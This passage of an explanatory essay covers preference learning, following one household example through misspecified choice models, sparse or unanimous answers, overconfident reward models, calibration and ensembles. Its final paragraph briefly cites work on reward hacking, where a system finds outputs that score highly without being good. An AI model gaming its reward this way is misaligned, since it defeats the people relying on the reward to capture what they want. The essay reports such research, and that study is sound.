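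Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters rated requests 13.19 points more harmful than the less consistent half did. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests. Their abstract presents the 13 points as the effect of removing these raters, but if both halves supplied equally many ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the average by only about 6.6. Part of the gap between the halves may come from the scale, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

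One defence of the usual method is that a person who picks quiet in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference for it, whatever causes the variation. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this where the variation reflects real considerations, but not where the person has no view or where the answer depends on wording or the order of the options. They leave open whether filtering out inconsistent people improves models that learn from the rest. In a shared house, such filtering would also take away somebody's vote.

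### How small a mistake is enough

These examples involve large departures from Boltzmann choice. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a tiny departure could also ruin an estimate, and constructed an example with a single observed action in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

A person picks a number a between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of

a^θ × (1 − a)^(1−θ)

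where θ, also between 0 and 1, is what the AI wants to learn. Low numbers pay best when θ is close to 0, and high numbers when θ is close to 1. The AI sees one choice, 0.999. It assumes Boltzmann-rational choice and infers that θ is close to 1. (Hong and colleagues put the action at exactly 1, but the reward there is 0 for every θ below 1, so the example needs a slightly lower number.)

The person is in fact Boltzmann-rational with one quirk. If their θ is below 0.001, they overvalue a tiny window around 0.999, giving every number in it a billion times its usual weight. An AI that knew about the quirk would infer from a choice of 0.999 that θ is close to 0, because that choice is far more probable when θ is below 0.001. An AI that doesn't know about the quirk is wrong by almost the whole range of θ. Yet if the window is a trillionth wide, the person picks a number in it only about once in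 1,700 choices and otherwise behaves exactly as the AI assumes.

Hong and colleagues prove that when the options form a continuous range, one can construct such a quirk for any set of observed choices, however small the permitted departure from the assumed model. But the quirk has to affect exactly the choices the AI happened to observe, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. In the example, a few hundred more choices would lean toward low numbers and correct the estimate.

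Their second theorem gives conditions under which small errors in the choice model cause only small errors in the inferred parameter. There must be a single true parameter, which the correct model would infer from the data. Both the real and the assumed choice probabilities must also be *strongly log-concave*, meaning that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downward at a rate of at least some constant c as the parameter changes. The expected squared error in the inferred parameter is then at most 2/c times the average divergence between the real and assumed choice probabilities.

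For the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, the curvature at a given gap is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of picking the preferred option. If gaps can't exceed 1, c is 0.20. If they can reach 3, it is 0.045, and if they can reach 6, it is 0.0025, which makes the guarantee about 80 times weaker than for a limit of 1. Without a limit, no positive c exists, so there is no guarantee. The guarantee is therefore weakest where a spurious extreme utility would arise.

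Some people don't meet the conditions. If Ana follows a strict rule, her choices don't depend on her gap, so the correct model wouldn't infer any single gap from them. Someone with no settled view has no true gap to infer. Even ordinary planning can violate log-concavity. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is best when a certain reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. Short-sightedness fits the theory better, since they can bound the divergence by a multiple of the difference between the person's discount factor and the assumed one.

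Hong and colleagues also tested the theory on people. Ten participants played a game about landing a spacecraft, and the unknown parameter was the position of the landing pad. Many crashed too early because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a model to imitate the pooled play. They then moved the AI's assumed model of the player step by step from near-perfect play toward this imitation, and the error in the inferred position fell. This supports the idea that better models of people give better estimates, but the position had to lie between 0 and 1, so the experiment couldn't produce an arbitrarily large estimate. The researchers warn that relying on the bound when its conditions fail could lead to catastrophically bad inference that nobody notices.

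### Why more answers do not help

Collecting more answers reduces the error from having too few, but it doesn't remove the error from a wrong choice model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when people don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, fitting it to unlimited data gives the closest Bradley-Terry approximation to their real choice frequencies. The fit gives more weight to pairs of options that appear more often.

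When Ana chooses between only two rules, any frequency strictly between 0 and 100 percent corresponds to some utility gap. A gap of +4.6 reproduces her 99 percent exactly, so the AI can't detect its mistake by checking the fit. A third option can expose the mistake, because the gap between the first and third options must equal the gap between the first and second plus the gap between the second and third. If the gaps implied by her choices don't add up this way, the AI settles on a compromise that depends on which pairs it asked about most. But adding options can't fix every error. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with hidden context, no method that uses only comparisons can always rank options by their average utility, even with unlimited data.

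Meanwhile the AI becomes more certain. After 1,000 of Ana's habitual choices, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for her gap runs from about 4.0 to 5.2. After 10,000 it runs from 4.4 to 4.8, though her true gap is still +1. Any safeguard that discounts estimates for statistical uncertainty will therefore discount this one less with every evening she keeps to her rule.

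## Extreme estimates from few answers

Even with the right β and the right choice model, an AI can badly overestimate Ana's gap if it has only a few of her answers. Suppose her true gap is +1, she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, and the AI knows that this is how she chooses. It asks her d times which rule she would like that evening, and she picks quiet W times. If p is her chance of picking quiet, any particular record with W quiet answers has probability p^W × (1 − p)^(d − W), which is largest when p = W/d. The AI therefore takes her share of quiet answers as its estimate of p and runs the Bradley-Terry formula backwards:

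inferred gap = (1/β) × log(W / (d − W))

where log is the natural logarithm. Four quiet answers out of five give a gap of +1.39, and five out of five give an infinite one, as an unbroken habit would.

Unanimous answers can easily arise by chance when there are few of them. Ana picks quiet 73.1 percent of the time, so the probability that she picks it every time is 39 percent for three answers, 21 percent for five, and 4 percent for ten. The resulting infinite gap decides the sum for rule A whatever the other four want, unless one of them has picked the open room every time. In that case the sum is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. If the AI asks each of the five housemates five times, the probability that at least one answers unanimously is 48 percent.

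Finite errors are harder for a programmer to notice than infinite ones, and they take more answers to go away. If the AI has the other four gaps right, rule A wins whenever the estimate for Ana exceeds +2, and nine quiet answers out of ten give +2.20. The chance that the estimate exceeds +2 is 21 percent with five answers, still 20 percent with ten, and 6.5 percent with twenty.

The usual correction adds half an answer to each count before taking the logarithm, so neither count can be zero. Five out of five then gives log(5.5/0.5) = 2.40, which is finite, but the inferred sum is +0.40 and the house still goes quiet at ten. The correction helps more with ten answers, because nine out of ten now gives +1.85 and only a unanimous record passes +2.

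### A thousand answers to a different question

The same problem can occur in a large dataset if some options have been compared only a few times. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options. Option 1 is worth 1, and options 2 and 3 are worth nothing. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of option 1 with option 2, but only one of option 1 with option 3. The estimated gap between options 1 and 2 will be close to the truth. With probability 0.73, option 1 wins its single comparison with option 3, and the maximum-likelihood estimate then puts option 1 infinitely far ahead of option 3. With probability 0.27, option 3 wins, and an AI that maximises the estimate picks a worthless option. An AI that has asked Ana about noise a thousand times but about the heating only once has the same problem.

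Collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't fix this. Zhu and colleagues prove that for a dataset of any size, there is a three-option problem in which the AI ends up with a worthless option at least 9 percent of the time. In their construction, each of n comparisons concerns the rare pair with probability 1/n. That pair then comes up exactly once about 37 percent of the time, and its single answer is misleading in 27 percent of those cases, so the dataset contains a single, misleading answer about the pair roughly 10 percent of the time.

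Their remedy is to soften the recorded answers, or labels, during training. Each label starts at 1 or 0, depending on which option won. On every pass through the data, the algorithm adjusts the utilities slightly to fit the labels, then moves each label part of the way toward the probability that the current utilities imply. For the common pair, a thousand comparisons bring the utility gap to roughly the right size before the labels have moved much. The rare pair's single comparison changes the gap only slightly on each pass, so its label moves to one half before the gap has grown. A label of one half favours neither option, so the inferred gap ends up near zero instead of infinite.

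The method depends on stopping in time. In the equations that Zhu and colleagues use to analyse it, the only resting point is a gap of zero with every label at one half, so a long enough run would push the common pair's gap toward zero as well. If an AI adds up utilities, a gap near zero also gives almost no weight to a housemate who has answered few questions, however much that person cares. A prior has a similar effect, but it makes explicit where an uncertain estimate should start and how strongly it should stay there.

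In a simulation with 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 options, the softened labels led to the best option. The standard estimate did not, and neither did a rival method that subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each score. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the rival method failed because nothing bounded the scores, and subtracting a finite allowance from an infinite score leaves it infinite. They ran this simulation with only one random seed, though they also report improvements with neural networks.

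### Answers that fit too well

A unanimous record is the simplest case of a more general condition. An AI will rarely ask the same question repeatedly. It is more likely to describe each house rule by features such as noise, cost and hours of cleaning, and to assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of those features. It can then use logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no data, to infer the weights from answers to many different questions.

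The data are *separable* if some set of weights scores the chosen option above the alternatives in every answer. Scaling up those weights always makes the observed answers more probable, so there is no finite maximum-likelihood estimate. Albert and Anderson published conditions for a finite estimate in 1984, and *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) locates the threshold beyond which one no longer exists for large datasets with random features.

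Separable data are easy to get. Suppose someone answers every question by flipping a coin. In a large dataset, some set of weights will almost certainly fit all the answers perfectly once there are more than half as many features as answers. If the person has real preferences, it takes even fewer features. An AI that asks a housemate 100 questions about rules that differ in 60 ways should expect a perfect fit and infinite weights, even if the housemate doesn't care about any of those differences.

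Finite estimates can also be much too large. In *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, Sur and Candès (2018) simulated 4,000 answers that depended on 800 features, or five answers per feature. Textbooks often treat five or ten as enough. The fitted weights were about 1.5 times as large as the true ones, close to the factor of 1.499 that their theory predicts. With ten answers per feature, the predicted factor falls to 1.168, which simulations closely matched.

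This inflation affects the sum just as a wrong β does, and it doesn't cancel because it depends on how many answers each person gave. If two housemates have equally strong preferences, but one gave five answers per feature and the other gave ten, the first gets about 28 percent more weight (1.499 divided by 1.168). The inflation factor is also larger for stronger preferences.

The reported uncertainty is also too small. In one simulation, the classical formula gave a standard error of 2.66 for features with no effect, but the estimates varied with a standard deviation of about 4.75. A safeguard based on the formula would therefore be too weak for these estimates.

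Sur and Candès also offer a correction. In their model, the inflation depends only on the ratio of features to answers and the overall strength of the preferences, expressed as one number. They estimate this strength by discarding answers at random until the rest become separable, which takes fewer discards when preferences are stronger. The AI could then divide its estimates by the inflation factor. However, their theory describes large datasets with independent features, and the simulations they used to check it had at least 2,000 answers, more than anyone in the house will give about quiet hours.

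### One answer from each of many people

A designer might give up on individual estimates and ask many people one question each. Individual errors would then average out, but the designer couldn't tell from the answers which option has the higher total utility.

Suppose two towns must each choose between a quiet rule and an open-room rule. In the first, 20 percent of residents have early shifts and a gap of +3, while the other 80 percent have a gap of −0.5. The average gap is +0.2, so quiet is the right rule. In the second, everyone has a gap of −0.03, so the open room is right. With β = 1, about 49.3 percent of single answers favour quiet in both towns, so adding more respondents will not distinguish them.

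Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much this can cost. They consider utilities between 0 and 1. A small minority values one special option at 1 and everything else at 0, while the majority values that option at 0 and all the others at some small amount. They balance the groups so that every option wins half its comparisons against every other. A rule that sees one answer per person can then only guess which option is special, although its average utility is higher than that of any other option by a factor of

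(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

When there are many options, no rule can guarantee a smaller loss than this. The factor is 1.08 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10. Counting choices comes close to adding up utilities when people choose noisily and no utility gap exceeds 1, because the chance of picking an option then rises almost linearly with the gap. The approximation breaks down when people choose more reliably.

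If each person answered the same question many times, the AI could recover each person's utilities and add them, as Gölz and colleagues point out, and the difficulty would disappear. Even a second answer helps. In the first town, 30 percent of residents who answer twice pick quiet both times, compared with 24 percent in the second, because the early-shift workers nearly always give the same answer both times. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) uses such pairs of answers to estimate how much gaps vary between people and to correct the training of language models accordingly. The correction is only approximate, but without these pairs the impossibility result of Siththaranjan and colleagues applies.

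### How many answers per person

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, ask how many repeated answers per person are enough. Their motivating case is Arena, a website where visitors vote between the responses of two unnamed chatbots and the votes determine a public ranking. Its January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Since visitors write their own prompts, few of those votes can have repeated an earlier comparison.

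In their model, each randomly drawn person compares one pair of options d times on one task. Every gap lies between −1 and +1, the AI knows β, and repeated answers are independent. The goal is to rank the options by average utility. Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between any two options, so it serves as the margin, measured per person.

Capping each person's estimate at ±1, the largest possible true gap, removes infinite estimates but biases the average. If someone's true gap is +1, the capped estimate can fall below +1 but can't rise above it, so it is too low on average. Suppose 35 percent of a crowd have a gap of +1 and 65 percent have a gap of −0.5, so the true average is +0.025. With β = 1 and five answers per person, the capped estimates average +0.64 in the first group and −0.36 in the second. This shrinks the stronger preference by 36 percent but the weaker one by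 only 28 percent, and the crowd's inferred average becomes −0.009. Recruiting more people only makes the AI more confident in the wrong sign. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of answers this method needs from each person grows at least in proportion to 1/Δ².

They get a much better result by removing the cap and replacing each logarithm with a harmonic number:

inferred gap = (1/β) × (H_W − H_(d−W))

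Here H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, and H_0 = 0, so a unanimous record gives a finite value. The correction works because the true gap is an infinite sum:

gap = (1/β) × [(p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + (p³ − q³)/3 + …]

where q = 1 − p. The quantity p³, for instance, is the chance that three answers in a row favour quiet, and an AI with at least three answers can estimate it without bias. The average of the harmonic estimate is exactly the first d terms of the sum. The missing terms shrink exponentially as d grows. In the crowd with the 35–65 split, five answers per person now give an average of +0.013, which has the right sign.

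With this correction, the number of answers needed per person grows only in proportion to log(1/Δ), so halving Δ adds a fixed number of answers instead of quadrupling the total. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do better than this logarithmic growth. With d answers per person, even an unlimited number of people would reveal only the population averages of p, p², and so on up to p^d. Two populations with the same values for all of these averages produce the same data, yet their average gaps can have opposite signs. The two towns have the same average p but different averages of p², which is why a second answer separates them. The largest difference that can stay hidden shrinks exponentially with d.

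Two other methods achieve the logarithm. One keeps the cap but replaces each capped estimate with a value from a precomputed table that nearly removes the bias. The other uses a randomly chosen number of each person's answers and gives extra weight to the later terms of the sum to compensate for the times it stops early.

Aiyer and Shao compared all four methods in simulations with five options and β = 1. In one series, the two closest options divided the crowd much as in the 35–65 example. The table gives the fewest answers per person, among the numbers they tried, with which each method ranks the options correctly given an unlimited crowd.

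| Δ | Capped average | Lookup table | Harmonic numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| 0.015 | 512 | 12 | 4 |
| 0.005 | 4,096 | 16 | 8 |
| 0.002 | 24,576 | 16 | 12 |

The method with random stopping needed the same maximum as the harmonic one but used at most 2.24 answers per person on average.

The capped average fails this badly only in difficult populations. When Aiyer and Shao made 30 percent or more of the simulated cases uncontroversial, one answer per person was enough at Δ = 0.015. They also built a population from Arena votes by grouping the prompts into 30 clusters and estimating how five language models compared in each. With the clusters in their natural proportions, one answer was again enough. When they reweighted the clusters to make the capped average fail, it needed 96 answers and the harmonic method needed four.

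The crowd also has to be very large. With 32 answers per person, the harmonic method correctly ranked the models in this reweighted population in 60 percent of simulations with 100,000 cases and in 99.95 percent with a million. The capped average never ranked them correctly with a million cases.

### From the crowd back to the house

The harmonic correction makes errors cancel across many people, but it doesn't make any one person's estimate accurate. If the AI asks Ana five times, the possible results are:

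| Quiet answers out of 5 | How often, if her true gap is +1 | Maximum likelihood | Capped at ±1 | Half-count patch | Harmonic numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21% | +∞ | +1 | +2.40 | +2.28 |
| 4 | 38% | +1.39 | +1 | +1.10 | +1.08 |
| 3 | 28% | +0.41 | +0.41 | +0.34 | +0.33 |
| 2 | 10% | −0.41 | −0.41 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| 1 | 2% | −1.39 | −1 | −1.10 | −1.08 |
| 0 | 0.1% | −∞ | −1 | −2.40 | −2.28 |
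| Average | | none | +0.64 | +0.96 | +0.93 |

Across many people exactly like Ana, the harmonic estimate averages +0.93, close to the true value. But one in five of them gets an estimate of +2.28, which is enough to overturn the house's decision if the other four estimates are right. The old half-count patch gives almost the same results, because harmonic numbers grow nearly like logarithms.

In practice the other four estimates would be noisy as well. If the AI asks all five housemates five times each and uses harmonic numbers, the inferred sum averages −0.99 over many such houses, almost exactly the true −1. Yet the sum favours the wrong rule in 31 percent of houses, and in 62 percent of the houses where Ana gives the same answer all five times. The estimate is therefore reliable when averaged over a town, but not for a single house.

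Capping, the worst method for the crowd, would protect this house from Ana's lucky streak by limiting her estimate to +1. But if she had the early shift and a true gap of +3, capping would still hold her at +1, and the AI would wrongly open the common room. The harmonic estimate would be closer in that case, averaging +2.01, but it can't exceed +2.28 after five answers. Its guarantee of a small bias assumes gaps no larger than 1, so it doesn't cover a gap of +3. Ana would give five quiet answers out of five 78 percent of the time with a gap of +3 and 21 percent of the time with a gap of +1, and the AI would assign her the same estimate in both cases.

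All of these figures are correct only if repeated answers are independent, but people who hear the same question five times tend to remember what they said. Gölz and colleagues' model allows a person's repeated answers to be perfectly correlated. If Ana always repeats her first answer, her record is unanimous. The harmonic estimate is then +2.28 with probability 73 percent and −2.28 with probability 27 percent, so it is never close to her true gap of +1.

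## Overconfident reward models

So far the AI has kept a tally of each housemate's answers to each question. Developers of language models rarely have such tallies. They train a *reward model*, a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the score, for how much people like the response. In this training, each response usually appears in only one comparison. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with the chatbot ranking site Arena, where 130 chatbots were compared more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons each. The network can still score each response because it represents responses as lists of numbers and learns how those numbers relate to people's choices. Similar responses therefore get similar scores.

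For each comparison, training lowers the loss

−log σ(score of chosen response − score of rejected response)

where σ is the logistic function. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen response leads by 1, 0.05 at a lead of 3 and 0.00005 at a lead of 10. It keeps falling and never reaches zero. If the data contain the same pair several times with mixed answers, the two kinds of answer pull the gap in opposite directions. But when each pair appears only once, nothing in the data pulls its gap back. A network large enough to fit every label can always lower the loss by stretching all the gaps further, just as in the separable data that Albert and Anderson described.

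*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows how this affects a language model trained on the scores. Developers usually add a penalty, with strength τ, that keeps the new model close to the original one. The best model under this objective multiplies the original odds between two responses by exp(gap/τ). If one response wins every comparison, even by chance, the Bradley-Terry gap is infinite and the other response gets probability zero, however strong the penalty.

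### What keeps the scores finite

Reward models have finite scores in practice because developers stop training before the model fully fits the data. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting is crucial to the success of the standard method, and that direct preference optimization loses this protection because it skips the reward model. Developers can limit scores by stopping training early, penalising large scores, or softening the labels, for example by recording 0.95 instead of 1 for the chosen response.

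How far the scores grow then depends on the settings. Suppose the data contain a single answer from Ana, in favour of quiet, and the AI fits only her gap, starting from zero. Her true gap is +1.

| What limits the gap | Loose | Medium | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softened label instead of 1 | 0.99: +4.6 | 0.95: +2.9 | 0.90: +2.2 |
| Penalty of (λ/2) × gap² | λ = 0.001: +5.2 | λ = 0.01: +3.4 | λ = 0.1: +1.6 |
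| Stopping after some number of steps of size 1 | 1,000: +6.9 | 100: +4.6 | 10: +2.3 |

The evidence is the same in all nine cases, and in eight of them the estimate exceeds +2. That is enough for the house to get rule A if the other four estimates are right. Developers choose these settings to make the network predict new comparisons well or the finished chatbot perform well. They can meet either goal without learning how much anybody cares, so the scale of the scores is an accident of training.

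This accident is usually harmless, and researchers take advantage of that. In *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, Xue, An and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots on the answers of 100 simulated annotators, who differed in β, in short-sightedness and in how often they gave the wrong answer by mistake. Their reward model first converts each input into an intermediate code, and a penalty pulls the codes toward one fixed distribution. Researchers usually give such a penalty a small weight, but Xue and colleagues set it to 100 because a strong penalty narrowed the range of scores and the robots learned better. They reason that only relative rewards affect what a robot does.

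Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used to pick the best response only has to rank the responses correctly, so any transformation of the true reward that preserves their order will do. That is no longer enough if an AI then adds up several users' scores. Sun and colleagues also prove that a network's predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow, under assumptions about smoothness and successful training. But they cap their measure of error, because a single overconfident prediction, such as a spurious extreme utility, could otherwise make it infinite.

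Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose changing the objective instead. The Bradley-Terry gap is the log-odds of a choice, so raising a probability from 99 to 99.6 percent adds about as much to the gap as raising it from 50 to 73 percent. Their method, IPO, values a response by the probability that people prefer it to a typical alternative, which can't exceed 1. Training then moves the model toward a finite target instead of an ever larger gap, so the penalty still constrains the model when annotators are unanimous. However, this value is a form of Borda count, so it also flattens strong preferences that are real.

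### A separate score function for each user

If training stretched all five housemates' gaps by the same factor, the factor would cancel in the sum, as a shared wrong β does. Models that score the same response differently for each user are dangerous because they can stretch one person's gaps more than another's.

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) built such a model in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* and ran into the problem. Their method has two networks. The first reads a few of a user's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over z, a list of numbers that describes the user. The second takes a response and a sample of z and outputs a score for that user. Training fits the scores to the user's choices while keeping the distribution of z close to a standard one.

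The researchers found that different values of z produced scores on vastly different scales. Their example compares scores of 100 and 50 with scores of 50 and 0, which predict the same choices. The gap is 50 in both cases, so the example shows only that adding a constant to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. Comparing a gap of 50 with a gap of 100 would better illustrate the difference in scale. Both gaps predict a practically certain choice, so the data barely distinguish them, and a network may assign a gap of 50 to one user and 100 to another.

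The uneven scales made it harder to train a single robot controller for all users and to find situations in which users disagree. Poddar and colleagues therefore replaced each raw score with the average probability that the user would prefer that situation to others in the data, which always lies between 0 and 1. In a simulated maze where users wanted the robot to go to different places, the rescaled rewards led to a higher success rate than the raw ones. Dividing each user's rewards by their average distorted them badly, but dividing by the maximum worked reasonably well. In a task where a robot arm moved a box to a user's preferred spot, dividing by the maximum did about as well as the new method. Poddar and colleagues point out that the data for this task contained no poor attempts.

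They also tested the method without scaling on text. With two simulated users, one who always preferred the more helpful answer and one who preferred the more honest answer, a personalised model based on GPT-2 predicted 75 percent of choices correctly, against 50 percent for a standard reward model. With four simulated users, the figures were 61 and 53 percent. This is good evidence that a few answers can reveal which kind of user someone is. But accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score, so it would be the same if one user's scores were ten times too large.

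In the house, the rescaled value of a rule is the probability that a person prefers it to the other rule. If Ana's inferred gap is +1, quiet gets 0.73 and the open room 0.27, a difference of +0.46. The other four people contribute −0.24 each, so the rescaled sum is −0.52. If the AI wrongly infers +3 for Ana, her difference grows only to +0.91 and the sum is −0.07, so the common room stays open. With rescaling, her inferred gap has to exceed +4.6 to overturn the choice, compared with +2 without rescaling.

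But the cap also applies to a true +3. If Ana has the early shift, the rescaled sum is still −0.07 and the AI opens the common room, even though A leads by 1 in the true sum. Rescaling also doesn't correct the scale, because the AI calculates the probabilities from the same raw scores. If training has stretched one person's gaps to 50 and shrunk another's to 0.5, the first person gets a full vote on every question and the second gets a quarter of a vote.

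### Two strong preferences determine a third

A reward model also assigns gaps to pairs that nobody has compared. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two options must equal the sum of the gaps along any chain connecting them. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows that this makes some predictions extremely sensitive to small errors.

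Suppose the AI has never asked Ana to choose between quiet and the open common room, but it has compared each with a third rule that she dislikes, closing the kitchen at six. She prefers quiet to the closed kitchen with probability 0.99, and the open common room to the closed kitchen with probability 0.98. These probabilities correspond to utility gaps of 4.6 and 3.9. Quiet therefore leads the common room by 0.7, and the AI predicts that she would choose quiet 67 percent of the time.

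If the first probability is 0.999 instead, quiet leads the closed kitchen by 6.9. Its lead over the common room becomes 3.0, and the predicted probability rises to 95 percent. A change of less than one percentage point on a question about the kitchen turns Ana's mild preference into one that outweighs her four housemates. The AI would also have trouble telling the two probabilities apart. In 100 answers, the chance that Ana never picks the closed kitchen over quiet is 37 percent if the true figure is 0.99 and 90 percent if it is 0.999.

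Xu and Kankanhalli prove that there is no limit to this sensitivity as the known preferences approach certainty, and not only in the Bradley-Terry model but in any model where the probability is a smooth, symmetric function of the score gap. At 0.99 and 0.02, the third probability changes more than 20 times as fast as the first. (In their own example the first probability is 0.9999 and they report a third of about 0.96, but their formula gives 0.995.)

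They then looked for the effect in a trained language model. They generated artificial comparisons among dogs, cats and birds, with the first animal beating the second in 99 percent of cases. They varied how often the second beat the third, in steps of 5 percentage points, and left out all comparisons between the first and third. After training with direct preference optimization, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 200 questions about each test pair. Its preference between animals jumped from near 0 to near 1 after relatively small changes in the data. When the first animal beat the second only half the time, the preference changed much more gradually. Some of the jumps fell outside the regions that are sensitive according to the theory. Xu and Kankanhalli suspect that the model's existing biases or difficulties in training caused this. The experiment therefore supports the general warning better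 than the exact formula.

They conclude that a developer must either accept this fragility or weaken strong preferences in the model. Weakening them may do little harm in a single chatbot. But an AI that adds up utilities would lose some of the information about preference strength that distinguishes a sum from a vote.

### How well scores match human agreement

If score gaps were accurate log-odds, the probabilities calculated from them would be *calibrated*, meaning that people would prefer a response in 80 percent of the pairs where the model gives it an 80 percent chance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single Bradley-Terry score is not a calibrated probability and that systems that need reliable probabilities must add a calibration step.

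The usual measure is the *expected calibration error*. Researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average these differences, giving fuller bins more weight. A low value can be misleading. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out that a model gets a perfect score if it ignores its input and always predicts the average success rate.

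Xu and Kankanhalli ran two public reward models on the same 8,552 pairs of responses, for which they knew which response a person had preferred, and converted the score gaps to probabilities with the Bradley-Terry formula. The larger model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, gave the preferred response a probability of at least 0.99 in 1,795 pairs, while a much smaller model based on DeBERTa did so in only 167. In 1,184 pairs, the larger model gave the preferred response a probability below 0.05. The published counts imply that people disagreed with at least 26 percent of the predictions the larger model made with more than 95 percent confidence. This figure would be below 5 percent for a calibrated model, and it was between 1.5 and 12 percent for the smaller model.

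The larger model may well choose better responses despite this. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its developers trained it partly to predict ratings rather than choices, and on a different dataset. Its score gaps therefore needn't be log-odds, and these conversations probably differed from its training data. Dividing all its scores by some constant would make it less overconfident without changing which response it scores higher. But adding its raw scores to the smaller model's would give the larger model far more weight for no good reason.

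*WildReward* (2026) describes a correction of this sort. The researchers multiplied the score gaps by a slope, added an offset and applied the logistic function. They fitted the slope and offset on half of a benchmark and tested them on the other half, where confidence and accuracy differed by less than 3 percent on average. This works well for a reward model that serves everyone. If each user has a separate score function, however, one slope could be right on average but leave Ana's gaps too large and her housemates' too small, so the AI would need a correction for each person.

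A high leaderboard position is also an imperfect guide to a reward model's calibration. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measured calibration on RewardBench 2, a benchmark where a reward model must pick the best of four responses. Well-calibrated models tended to be accurate too, but the correlation was imperfect, so a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

These benchmarks treat one response as correct. Zhang and colleagues studied disagreements about which response is better, using the individual judgments in MultiPref (10,000 pairs, four annotators each) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs, three to five annotators each). After excluding pairs that everyone rated as a tie or only slightly different, they found opposing preferences in 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2's. Most of these disagreements came from ambiguous prompts or differences in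 taste, such as how long or technical an answer should be, rather than from annotators' mistakes.

The reward models hardly registered the disagreement. One model, which Zhang and colleagues trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings from 1 to 5, gave the following average gaps between the two responses:

| How the annotators judged the pair | Average score gap |
|---|---|
| They agreed on the better response | 1.57 |
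| Most saw a tie | 0.86 |
| They disagreed | 1.22 |
| They disagreed, with strong preferences on both sides | 1.34 |

The gap for pairs on which annotators disagreed most was 85 percent as large as the gap for pairs on which they agreed. Skywork-Reward, a large Bradley-Terry model, gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 0.84 when annotators agreed and still gave it 0.76 when most of them judged the pair a tie. Training on every annotator's judgment instead of the majority's made models less confident overall, but they still failed to distinguish pairs on which annotators disagreed from pairs on which they agreed.

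A personalised model can still have this problem. When Ana has answered only a few questions, her scores on the rest come mostly from patterns the network learned from other people. If the network is overconfident about late-night noise, her score for it can be overconfident too.

### What ensembles and uncertainty heads detect

A common safeguard is an *ensemble*, several reward models trained on the same data from different random starting points. Where their outputs differ, the AI can be more careful. An ensemble could catch the problem with the kitchen. One network might learn a probability of 0.99 that Ana prefers quiet to the closed kitchen, while another learns 0.9999. Both fit her answers almost equally well, but the first puts her gap between quiet and the common room at +0.7 and the second puts it at +5.3.

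Ensembles can't detect errors that all their members share. Each member's error has a shared part and an individual part. Averaging many members shrinks the individual part, and the spread between members shows how large it is, but averaging doesn't reduce the shared part and the spread doesn't reveal it. Suppose Ana chooses carefully, with a β of 3, but every network assumes that β is 1. Five networks might estimate her gap at +2.8, +2.9, +3.0, +3.1 and +3.2. These estimates agree closely, but they are all about 2 too high.

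A chance run of identical answers can also cause the same error in all the networks. If Ana happens to give five quiet answers out of five, every network trains on the same unanimous record, and if they share the same penalty or stopping rule, they will inflate her estimated utility gap by similar amounts. A developer could train each network on a different random sample of Ana's answers, drawn with replacement, to see how much an estimate depends on one unusual answer among many, but this wouldn't expose the error here because every sample from a unanimous record is also unanimous.

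How an AI combines the members can make this worse. Xue and colleagues give more weight to members whose intermediate code for an input is further from the fixed distribution, because a network that has learned nothing about an input tends to output that distribution unchanged. The weight grows exponentially with the distance. If four members are at distance 1 and the fifth is at distance 3, the fifth gets 65 percent of the weight. This weighting improved learning in their simulations, where all the annotators judged by the same true reward. In Ana's case, the most overconfident network could determine her score.

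Xu and Kankanhalli cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues on a related problem, reward hacking, in which a system finds outputs that score highly without being good. The paper's title states the finding that ensembles ["mitigate but do not eliminate"] reward hacking.

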